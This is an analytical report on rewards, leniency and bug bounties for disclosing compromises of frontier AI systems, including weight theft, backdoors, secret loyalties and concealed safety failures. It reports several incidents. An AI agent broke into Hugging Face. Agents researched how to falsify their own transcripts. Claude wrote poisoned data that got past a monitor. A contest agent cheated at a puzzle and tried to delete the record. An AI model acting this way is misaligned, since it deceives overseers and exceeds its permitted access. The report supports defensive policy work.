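# Incentives for Adversaries and Insiders to Disclose Compromises of AI Systems

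## What counts as a compromise, and who knows about it

Disclosure incentives are payments, protections and reduced penalties that authorities and companies offer people for reporting a wrong or a danger they know about. Competition authorities are lenient with members of price-fixing cartels who confess, some financial regulators pay informants, and software companies pay for reports of flaws in their products. With advanced artificial intelligence, the reports worth paying for are those revealing that someone has stolen, altered or broken into a system, or that its developer is hiding a serious safety failure.

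This report concerns general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable of these models, makes one by running a program over enormous quantities of text and other data. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model gives good answers. No engineer writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, which makes tampering hard to spot. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that security tools can flag a modified line of ordinary code, whereas bad training data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace. The people who planted the data still know about it, and some of their colleagues may too.

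### Vulnerability and compromise

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit. A compromise is an actual breach: theft, tampering, unauthorised access or a concealed serious safety failure. In October 2026 the security firm Xint described a vulnerability at OpenAI. Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the flaw let researchers move written reasoning from one model to another, which could have made it cheaper to build a rival by imitation. If a competitor had used the flaw for that purpose, it would have been a compromise.

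A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities. The one described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* rewards people who identify worrying jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A contractor who reported seeing a colleague copy the model's weights would earn nothing under an offer worded this way, though the company would surely rather have that report than another jailbreak.

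A compromise may not involve a vulnerability, since an employee can misuse access that the job requires. Researchers find vulnerabilities by looking for them, often with permission. But people learn of a compromise by taking part in it, working near it or running the company where it happened, and each of those positions gives them a reason to keep quiet.

### Kinds of compromise

Theft of model weights is the simplest compromise to describe. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or account bans. The original stays in place, so nothing goes missing that would alert the owner. Banerjee and Aarne think criminals who want money have much more to gain from stealing weights than from tampering with a model.

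Tampering changes what a model does while leaving it in place. Some of it is sabotage that makes the model less capable, which ordinary performance tests tend to reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only under conditions the attacker chose. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens it to an instruction to carry out a certain malicious act when a certain phrase appears. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put a backdoor into R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

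Tampering can also give a model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden, deliberately instilled disposition to serve a particular person or group (the "principal"). The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* names a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as possible principals. It also cites a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Observers cannot tell from such behaviour alone whether anyone intended it, but someone who was present when the decisions were made could say. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of early 2026 could not yet scheme for a principal on their own initiative, but expected that this might soon change.

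Unauthorised access means that an intruder has reached systems or data without permission, whether or not anything is missing afterwards. The intruder can be an AI model. In July 2026 a model under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). That same month Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company attributed these cases partly to a failure of its own operational security.

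Safeguards can also fail in use, when a customer gets past them and does harm with a model that is still intact and in its owner's hands. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a spying campaign, disrupted by Anthropic in 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. The paper also introduces a detection method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation it has just had. Since June 2026, this method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which shows that a developer with full logs can still not know what its customers are doing.

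A developer can conceal a serious safety failure even when no attacker is involved. Managers might bury a test result that showed dangerous behaviour, or let customers believe that a safeguard was on when it had been switched off. Outside reviewers are badly placed to notice such concealment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, who worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based their 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, reviewers who rely on a company's report can assess only what the company has chosen to write down.

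### Why inspecting the model is not enough

Examining a model cannot show that someone copied it, because copying doesn't change the model. It also cannot show that an intruder read the company's files or that managers hid a result. Inspection should work best for detecting tampering, because the evidence is in the model itself, but even then the results are discouraging.

Attackers can compromise a model through its training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They then imagine a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of planted text from a training set of 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. They calculate that an attacker would still succeed if 287 million tokens were poisoned, or 0.00029 per cent of the set. Real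 filters also throw away good data, so a developer cannot simply make them stricter.

Anthropic has tested this kind of screen against a Claude model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told Claude to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those the company uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would act against its developers' intentions. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The test deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor, and the monitor is only one of several defences. An insider (an employee, former employee or contractor with inside access or knowledge) might get that much practice, but few outsiders would.

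Testing the finished model's behaviour is difficult for a different reason. As *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) explains, a hidden behaviour lies dormant on ordinary inputs, and the auditor does not know what would trigger it. To measure how much this matters, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an openly available model to encourage users, under certain conditions, towards extreme acts that would favour one politician, and to behave as a normal assistant otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations that met those conditions and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not.

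They then ran five standard audits, telling the auditors more about the secret loyalty each time. Auditors who knew only that the model might have one found it 0 per cent of the time, as did those whom Lamerton and Roger told what conditions triggered it. When the auditors had the politician's name, they found it between 0 and 17 per cent of the time, depending on the technique and the model. Each figure is based on only thirty answers, so 17 per cent is five answers. Screening the training data worked better, though outside auditors seldom have that data. An AI monitor picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the mix, but with less precision than at higher concentrations.

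The third approach, reading the weights directly, has had some success. Microsoft's scanner reconstructs likely trigger phrases without knowing in advance what the backdoor does, and the company reports few false alarms on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and can miss other kinds of backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a way to read part of a trigger from the weights without running the model, but also shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues summed up a research programme started in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. They found that statistical analysis of weights becomes much less effective on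 large, complex models, that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it has gone, and that large language models remain an unsolved security problem.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, may eventually change this. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates less on understanding models fully and more on work likely to help safety within 18 months. Monitors that inspect a model's internal activity still need to be improved and evaluated. Lindsey considers this more urgent than before because the main alternative, reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, may work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute similarly warns that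 some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in faced part of this problem. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that staff from METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the AI agents had written. The agents had researched how to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the ones it evaluated. The investigators could not question the main model involved.

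A witness can make the search much shorter, but how much depends on what the witness knows. For a backdoor with a fixed trigger, the trigger is nearly all an auditor needs. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that tests of a model's output fail while the trigger is unknown, and that a few direct queries expose the backdoor once the auditor has it. For a secret loyalty, by Lamerton and Roger's figures, knowing the principal's name helps more than knowing the conditions, but most audits fail even with the name. The date of the tampering may help as much as either, since developers routinely save copies of a model during training and could return to one saved before the tampering.

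Testimony can also mislead. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor full details of the secret loyalty, the smallest model produced loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits before anyone had trained it to be loyal. Those audits would have appeared to confirm a false accusation against the model.

### Who knows

Six kinds of people and organisations may know about a compromise or the weakness behind it. Each has something different to lose by disclosing what they know, so no single programme reaches them all.

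| Holder | What they usually know | What they fear | Mechanism aimed at them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researcher | A vulnerability and how to reproduce it; now and then, traces of someone else's breach | A lawsuit or prosecution for having tested the system; no payment | Bug bounty, with a safe harbour (a promise that nobody will sue or prosecute over conduct within stated rules) |
| Attacker | What they took or changed, how and when | Prison; retaliation, if the attacker is a state; loss of the profits | Immunity or rewards; bounties that compete with exploit brokers, who buy ways of attacking software and resell them |
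| Accomplice | Their own part in the compromise, and who else took part | Prosecution; revenge from partners; a partner confessing first | Leniency (a published promise of reduced or no punishment for a participant who reports and cooperates) |
| Innocent employee | An odd record, a conversation, a test result that never reached the regulator | Dismissal; a lawsuit over confidentiality; trouble finding other work | Anti-retaliation protection; whistleblower awards, usually a share of the resulting penalty |
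| Company | Logs, test results, the findings of internal investigations | Fines, lawsuits, lost customers, help to competitors | Legal duties to report; lighter penalties for companies that report themselves |
| Government | Intelligence about foreign theft; vulnerabilities that its agencies found or bought | Exposing its sources; losing a tool for its own spying | Equities process (the procedure for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it) |

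Attackers vary most in what could persuade them to disclose a compromise. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to tamper with a frontier model, and states hold back for fear of diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation if someone traces the attack to them. A bounty will not tempt a foreign intelligence service, but it might tempt an employee the service recruited, who would personally face criminal charges. Banerjee and Aarne believe that no court has yet tested how the main US computer-crime statute applies to staff who use legitimate access to subvert a model, so the employee may not know how serious the charges would be, which would make a promise of immunity hard to value.

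When the attacker is an AI agent, as at Hugging Face, there is no one on the attacking side to make these offers to, and the company that was running the agent is the one that knows about the compromise.

Innocent employees tend to know only part of what happened in a compromise, and good security means each of them knows less. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers divide the work on data filters among separate teams so that no single insider understands the whole. They concede that this concentrates power in the few who do. It also leaves fewer people able to recognise tampering.

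Some people in a company may know about a compromise while others don't. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as a danger because senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite the frauds at Enron and Theranos and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as precedents. An employee who reports a model's suspected secret loyalty internally could be reporting it to the person the model serves, so the employee would need a way to report it outside the company.

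## Working out whether someone would disclose

That employee might still decide not to report outside the company, because reporting could end their career and staying silent carries no penalty. Accomplices and companies face a similar choice, with more at stake either way. Economists who study law enforcement treat the choice as a comparison between two sums of money. Most of the figures have to be guesses, but the comparison still shows which change to a programme would do most to encourage a particular person to disclose.

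### The two sums

Silence is worth:

B − pS

B is what silence still earns the person, p is the chance of getting caught, and S is the sanction that would follow. Disclosure is worth:

qR + M − C − (1 − m)S

R is the reward, and q is the chance that the authority accepts the report and pays. M is the moral value that the person places on reporting, and C is the cost of retaliation. The small m is the share of the sanction that the authority forgives, which leaves (1 − m)S for the person to bear. The person discloses when the second sum exceeds the first. Solving for the reward gives:

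R > (B + C − M + (1 − m − p)S) / q

All values are in money, so S includes whatever the person would pay to stay out of prison. The calculation also treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $5 million as being as bad as a certain loss of $0.5 million, which many people would dispute. The figures in the table are invented.

| Term | Innocent employee | Accomplice | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
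| B, gain from silence | 0 | $0.3m | Cutting off the profits of the compromise |
| p, chance of getting caught | Irrelevant | 0.1 | Better detection; a partner who might confess |
| S, sanction | 0 | $5m | Legislation; prosecutors' charging decisions |
| q, chance of acceptance and payment | 0.2 | Irrelevant without a reward | Clear rules on evidence; enough staff to read reports |
| R, reward | To be found | 0 | The programme's budget and rules |
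| M, moral value | $0.4m | 0 | Evidence that reports lead to action |
| C, cost of retaliation | $1.0m | $0.5m | Anonymity; anti-retaliation protection |
| m, share forgiven | Irrelevant | 1 (full immunity) | Published leniency terms |

### An innocent employee

Suppose an employee of a frontier developer finds records suggesting that a colleague copied the model weights. The employee took no part and gains nothing from hiding it, so silence is worth zero. Disclosure is worth 0.2R + $0.4m − $1.0m, where R is the reward, so the employee will report only if the reward is above $3.0 million.

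$3.0 million is a lot of money to raise. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, so it would have to collect at least $10 million to pay that much. If a foreign intelligence service took the weights, there might be no penalty to share.

Halving the cost of retaliation reduces the necessary reward to $0.5 million, while doubling the chance of acceptance and payment, from 0.2 to 0.4, reduces it only to $1.5 million. Because q is 0.2, every dollar of retaliation costs that the law prevents takes five dollars off the necessary reward. If C fell below $0.4 million, this employee would report without a reward.

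Someone with no moral motive would not disclose. In *Whistleblowing*, their survey of the research, Bigus and Momsen (2023) say that protection reduces what people lose by reporting but gives them no reason to report. When C, M and R are all zero, disclosure and silence are worth the same.

These figures may understate how much protection matters, because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If this employee felt every dollar lost as keenly as two dollars gained, the $1.0 million would count as $2.0 million and the necessary reward would rise to $8.0 million. Bigus and Momsen describe Oelrich's argument that penalties for keeping quiet could therefore work better than rewards for speaking. They doubt that enforcement agencies could make much use of such penalties, since it is hard to prove that someone knew and said nothing.

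### An accomplice

Now suppose someone helped steal the weights and still makes $0.3 million from the theft. Silence is worth $0.3 million − 0.1 × $5 million, or −$0.2 million. Disclosure with full immunity but no reward is worth −$0.5 million, because former partners may take revenge and employers may refuse to hire a confessed thief. The accomplice therefore loses less by staying silent, even with full immunity on offer.

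If the accomplice fears that a partner will confess, p might rise to 0.2. Silence would then be worth minus $0.7 million, and the accomplice would disclose. Disclosure is the better choice once p exceeds 0.16. Competition authorities create this fear deliberately by offering the best terms to the first cartel member to come forward. A reward could also induce disclosure with p still at 0.1, but if q is 0.2, it would have to exceed $1.5 million, and paying a thief that much would be hard to defend in public.

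With p at 0.2, partial immunity leads the accomplice to confess only if the authority forgives more than 96 per cent of the sanction. Even with a promise of full immunity, an accomplice who saw a 5 per cent chance that prosecutors would break it would stay silent, because 5 per cent of the $5 million sanction is $0.25 million, which exceeds the $0.2 million margin in favour of confessing.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied a simpler case, in which the offender faces no retaliation and gains nothing further from silence. Such an offender confesses if the sanction for confessing is no greater than the expected sanction for silence, pS, where p is the chance of getting caught and S is the sanction if caught. The authority must therefore forgive at least (1 − p)S. With a $5 million sanction and a one-in-ten chance of detection, it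 can charge at most $0.5 million and must forgive the other 90 per cent.

A discount of that size need not encourage crime, because someone deciding whether to commit the offence expects to lose $0.5 million whether or not they would confess afterwards. The authority no longer has to search for the people who confess, and offenders who dislike risk get a known penalty instead of a gamble. Kaplow and Shavell used this reasoning to prove that adding self-reporting to any enforcement scheme without it can produce the same behaviour at lower enforcement cost. Their proof leaves out the cost of processing confessions, which they accept could outweigh the saving for minor offences.

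The accomplice to the weight theft doesn't fit that case, because C and B are both above zero. With p at 0.1, a $0.5 million sanction for confessing would make disclosure worth minus $1.0 million, far less than staying silent. The authority therefore has to forgive more than Kaplow and Shavell's rule allows, which weakens deterrence. With p at 0.2, a person thinking of joining the theft would expect to end up $0.7 million worse off by staying silent afterwards, but only $0.5 million worse off by confessing with immunity. Immunity also adds some deterrence, because everyone else in the group could confess too.

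A heavier sanction can also make confession less likely. Suppose the authority forgives 80 per cent of the sanction, S, for those who confess, and the chance of getting caught, p, is 0.1. Doubling S from $5 million to $10 million adds $1.0 million to the cost of confessing but only $0.5 million to the expected cost of silence. Raising S encourages confession only when the share left unforgiven is smaller than p.

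The terms need to be even more generous when the penalty is prison. Kaplow and Shavell suspected that the first year of a sentence hurts more than each later year. If so, an offender with a one-in-ten chance of being caught would rather risk ten years in prison than confess and serve one year for certain, and an authority that offered to cut the sentence from ten years to one would get few confessions.

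They also thought that the discount should be large if the person confesses while the police have little evidence, and small once they have a lot. If the police know that a crime took place but not who did it, one confession ends the search. Theft of model weights is usually a harder case, because the developer may not know there is anything to investigate, and one thief's confession would not rule out another theft. Since p is low in these conditions, the discount has to be close to total.

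Kaplow and Shavell thought that so many offenders stay silent partly because some underestimate the risk of punishment or do not realise they have broken a rule, while others know that detection is unlikely. They also thought the discounts on offer were often too small. A bigger discount would not persuade a contractor to disclose copying a file if they don't know it was a crime.

### How large a reward should be

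An authority cannot offer leniency to people who took no part in an offence, so the main question is how much to pay them. In *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), Yehonatan Givati looked for the smallest reward that would deter the wrongdoing. He found that it should rise with what the informant personally stands to lose. He suggested that a young employee of a start-up might need more than a car worker close to retirement, because the younger person has more future earnings to lose. The reward should also rise as true reports become more likely to fail, as in the formula above, where a lower q raises R.

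Givati's third factor is the wrongdoer's gain compared with the sanction. Surprisingly, a less serious offence, with a smaller sanction, can require a larger reward. If a company would gain $10 million by hiding a failed safety test and the fine is $100 million, a one-in-ten chance of exposure is enough to cancel the gain. If the fine is only $20 million, the chance has to be one in two, and making reports that likely takes a larger reward. By this reasoning, legislators who set low fines for new AI offences would need to offer informants more. Givati found none of his factors in the rules that the SEC and the US tax authority used to set awards.

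If false reports often succeed, an honest company risks a fine anyway and has less to gain from staying honest. Up to a point, the best response is a larger reward, because it increases true reports by more than false ones. Beyond that point, Givati (2016) found in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* that the best reward drops to zero. The best reward also rises and then drops to zero as reporting does more harm to the informant. Givati reasoned that when the harm is great enough, society is better off tolerating the offence.

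Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, apply Givati's work to AI. They expect wrongdoers to gain a great deal from breaking the rules and informants to give up lucrative careers in an industry where people know one another. Both are reasons for large rewards. They would keep the reward below the sanction, since otherwise an informant and a company could plan an offence together, pay the fine, collect the reward and split what was left.

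Givati would pay nothing only if the informant's personal loss were large compared with the harm from the offence. That seems unlikely for the worst AI compromises, even if disclosing one unjustly ruined the informant's career, because a stolen frontier model would do far more harm. It could easily be true of a minor breach of a reporting rule. Givati was also trying to deter offences, whereas a developer whose weights have already been stolen wants to find out quickly. A reward could be worth paying for that reason even if it deterred nobody.

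Givati also found that rewards are better than paying investigators when the risk of false reports is small, because a reward only transfers money, while investigating uses up working time. The case for informants may be stronger with AI, because investigators who examine a model for a backdoor or a secret loyalty often find nothing. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino add in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that where retaliation is severe, larger rewards should come with tougher penalties for lying, and that neither will work if the courts make too many mistakes.

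### Why motives change the answer

M covers several motives. In *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) considered people who report to clear their conscience, to do what is best for society, or to punish the wrongdoer. They left out rewards and asked how readily a regulator should follow up tips and how heavily it should punish. The best policy depended on the motive. In general, it was to set the penalty below the maximum and pursue only some complaints, even if pursuing them cost nothing.

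In the first example, the necessary reward depends on the employee's motive. If the $0.4 million is the value of a clear conscience, the employee gets it by reporting, whatever happens next. If it is the value of stopping the harm, the employee gets it only if somebody acts on the report. An employee who thinks there is a one-in-two chance of that should count only $0.2 million, which raises the necessary reward from $3.0 million to $4.0 million. A larger fine on the company will make reporting more attractive to an employee who wants to punish it, but may make reporting less attractive to one who wants to protect colleagues' jobs.

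Distrust of the authorities is common even among people who report. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, between 40 and 83 per cent of whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act. The range is wide because many of the records were unclear. All 30 came forward anyway, so the figure is probably higher among people who stayed silent.

Money can also change M. Givati (2018) describes Feldman and Lobel's survey experiment with more than 2,000 employees, which suggested that rewards may be unnecessary or even harmful when people already find the wrongdoing morally offensive. Suppose that a $3.5 million reward made the employee feel like a mercenary and halved M. Disclosure would then be worth $0.7m + $0.2m − $1.0m = −$0.1m, and the employee would stay silent even though the offer exceeded the original $3.0 million threshold. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this effect as mixed,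 and still favour rewards.

### What the sums leave out

Loyalty is hard to quantify. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, found across five studies that people's decisions about reporting varied with how much weight they gave to fairness relative to loyalty. A designer could subtract loyalty from M, but loyalty does not always favour silence. Bigus and Momsen mention an argument that strong loyalty to a company may lead an employee to report, presumably to save it from the wrongdoers. An employee's loyalty to a small research team could also conflict with their loyalty to the company.

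The formula is a worse guide when the motive is ideology. An engineer who gave a model a secret loyalty out of devotion to a leader or a country would see disclosure as betrayal, and no realistic payment would make up for that. A colleague who doesn't share the belief is more likely to disclose.

Many potential informants don't know whether they have seen a compromise. A strange entry in an access log may be a sign of theft or of routine maintenance. Beri and Baker note that breaches of AI rules may not be clear-cut, and suggest an advice service to help people judge whether they have reasonable grounds for a report. The formula assumes that the person has already made this judgment.

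It also assumes that the person decides only once, when they could wait and decide later. Iwasaki (2018), in *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, points out that regulators demand stronger evidence than a company's compliance office, so employees often cannot convince a regulator until well after they first notice something wrong. Suppose the employee in the first example could raise q from 0.2 to 0.4 by collecting evidence for six months. A $2 million reward would be too small today but more than enough after six months, so the employee would wait while the thief kept using the weights. If the reward is a share of a penalty that grows with the damage, the employee has another reason to delay.

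It is uncertain how much rewards delay reporting. Bigus and Momsen cite figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which the median fraud lasted 8 months at organisations that offered rewards and 13 months at those that didn't. The rewards may not have caused this difference, because organisations that offer them may also be better at catching fraud in other ways, but the figures give no sign that many people wait to report.

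An employee can also report inside the company first, an option the two sums leave out. In Iwasaki's economic model, as the reward for reporting outside the company rises, internal reporting first becomes more likely, then less likely, and finally stops. Losing internal reports could be harmful if an AI model has been tampered with and only the developer's own engineers can withdraw it quickly.

Finally, employers can react to the programme. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, consider employers who avoid hiring people likely to report them. They concede that direct evidence is hard to find, since no manager has a reason to admit to it. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a theoretical model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which very large rewards lead managers to tell their staff less, so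 that fewer people have anything to report. A frontier developer that already divides sensitive work among separate teams for security could also tell staff less to prevent reports, without anyone noticing that motive.

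## Setting the scope and terms of a bounty for outside researchers

Outside researchers risk wasted work and, occasionally, a lawsuit. Unlike insiders, they have no job at the developer to lose, and the developer cannot keep them ignorant by telling its staff less. A developer that offers a bug bounty controls most of the variables in their calculation. It chooses the reward, R, and its rules on scope and proof largely determine q, the chance that it accepts a report and pays. Its legal promises reduce C, which for an outsider is mainly the cost of legal action.

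Many AI companies publish no terms. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI companies from the product lists of the research firm Gartner. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and the wider web for each company's rules on reporting vulnerabilities, then classified what the rules covered. Ninety-six companies (36 per cent) had no public way to report a flaw. About 40 per cent paid bounties, and 16 per cent took reports under published rules but paid nothing. Only 48 companies (18 per cent) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among companies that supply models, about half mentioned AI vulnerabilities and only 8 per cent had no reporting channel. The data run to August 2025 and cover what companies publish, which may differ from how they treat reports.

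### What is in scope

Companies are most willing to accept reports of AI flaws that resemble ordinary security flaws. All nine policies in the study that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it. Nine of ten accepted reports of model extraction, which means copying or reconstructing a confidential model, and six of seven accepted reports of data poisoning. Only three of eleven accepted reports of jailbreaks.

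OpenAI (2026) set a similar scope when it opened its public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It pays for reports of text planted by an attacker hijacking a customer's AI agent, such as a model that browses the web for its user. It also pays for reports of other plausibly harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways around account controls such as bans. General jailbreaks are out of scope, including those that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a definite fix.

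Under rules dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic limits its public bounty to its infrastructure and code. Researchers can email jailbreaks to a separate address, but with no promise of a reward. Google excluded jailbreaks, alignment issues and prompt injections (planted text that a model mistakes for instructions) from the AI bounty it launched in October 2025, SecurityWeek reported. A prompt injection can still earn money from Google if it affects another person, for example by altering their account or leaking their data.

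The developers' reasons are mostly practical. Piao and colleagues quote Google's arguments that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every jailbreak may be infeasible. OpenAI used to exclude model-safety issues because it could not fix them directly, as it would a bug in code. Google adds in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* that the potential for abuse often comes with a useful feature, so the remedy is usually to limit large-scale exploitation and keep the feature. Companies in the study most often cited a lack of demonstrable impact (eight companies) and the model behaving as expected (seven).

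These are good reasons not to pay for reports of jailbreaks that produce rude language, but they are much weaker for a jailbreak that yields instructions for a biological weapon, because the victims would be people other than the user. A developer can also retrain the filter that missed the jailbreak, so the flaw is worth knowing about even if the fix is imperfect. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks of this kind, but in private programmes with separate rules.

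A scope limited to security also excludes many of the harms that reach the news. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of publicly reported AI incidents, while 5 per cent of companies accepted reports about them. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on media coverage, which probably favours such cases over less visible break-ins. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these problems through a dedicated channel, but do not say that companies should pay for reports of them.

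### Who may take part

Anthropic's public bounty is open to almost anyone, though its rules exclude people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions. OpenAI's Bio Bounty is much more selective. It began in April 2026 as a contest to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, meaning a single method that defeats the model's safeguards across a whole set of questions. In July OpenAI (2026) turned it into a continuing private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI decides whom to admit. There is an obvious case for vetting applicants, because a winning entry is a working method for getting dangerous biological information out of a model.

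Vetting reduces the number of testers, which is a drawback because a large crowd can do a lot of testing for little money. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early trial in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. Only detailed answers to all ten counted as success. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a later contest, held in February 2025, in which 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with a demonstration model. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, or about 18 cents per exchange, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

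*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a way to admit more people while still vetting them. Newcomers with no track record would first work in a test environment that holds nothing sensitive, where the developer can watch how they work.

Few safety bounties existed when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined them in 2023. It recommended three designs. In the one it preferred, an independent body or a government would define dangerous capabilities, and members of the public would win up to $1 million for showing that a released model had them. The other two were open contests judged by a developer's expert panel, with prizes up to $10,000, and private testing by trusted researchers, with prizes up to $100,000. The biology programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic are closest to private testing. In these programmes,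 the developer decides whether its own safeguards have failed, a problem that an independent organiser would avoid.

### What counts as proof

Under Anthropic's public rules, a researcher must supply a working demonstration and enough detail for the company to reproduce it. The company may close theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI models without paying. These rules keep the staff who read reports from being overwhelmed, and they work well for software because the same input usually produces the same failure.

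The same attack on a language model may work on some attempts and fail on others. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires a hijack of a customer's agent to work at least 50 per cent of the time. One objection to this threshold, raised in the Forum post, is that an attack can do substantial damage even if it rarely works. If planted text hijacks an agent 5 per cent of the time, an attacker who gets it in front of 1,000 agents can expect to hijack 50. At the same rate, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts on one agent has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

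Running more trials would exclude flukes just as well as requiring a minimum success rate. Fifty hijacks in 1,000 attempts are no more likely to be a fluke than five in ten. The programme's detailed terms, quoted in the post, accept less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a one-off. A designer could make that the main rule by specifying a number of trials and requiring a lower success rate for more harmful outcomes.

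OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt to get answers to all five of the company's biosafety questions, from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. Participants therefore knew exactly what would win, although OpenAI had discretion over whether to pay for a partial success.

An organiser cannot set an exact test for a bounty on behaviour that nobody has specified. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran such a contest in August and September 2025, seeking cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes the judging. Each entrant submitted a prompt and a self-contained software environment so that the organisers could rerun the case. The organisers ran it with an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model, used a language model to pick out signs of genuine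 misalignment, and then reviewed all the examples themselves.

The behaviour had to meet eight criteria. It had to arise without contrived prompting, cause real harm or an ethical violation, and be plausible, novel and within reach of current or near-future AI. The threat also had to be understandable to a non-expert and explainable in two or three sentences. The eighth criterion was "viral potential".

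From 295 submissions, the organisers chose nine winners and paid them between $250 and $1,000 each, $3,750 in all. In the top entry, the agent was told to solve a puzzle by hand but wrote a program to solve it instead. When the game detected the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file that recorded it. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could keep refining a prompt until it met the criteria. The winning cases are therefore evidence that agents can behave this way, but they provide little evidence of how often agents do. Judging entries on viral potential made sense for a contest meant to raise public awareness. A developer looking for compromises should leave that criterion out, because the first sign of a theft may be a dull entry in a log.

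### What the developer pays

The largest awards are for conventional security flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reported the latest increase in November (*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty launched in March with a top award of $7,500, and OpenAI decides the actual amount (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program pays up to $30,000 (Expert Insights, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*).

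| Programme | What earns the top award | Top award | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | An exceptional critical security flaw | $172,000 (November 2026) | Pogorelec |
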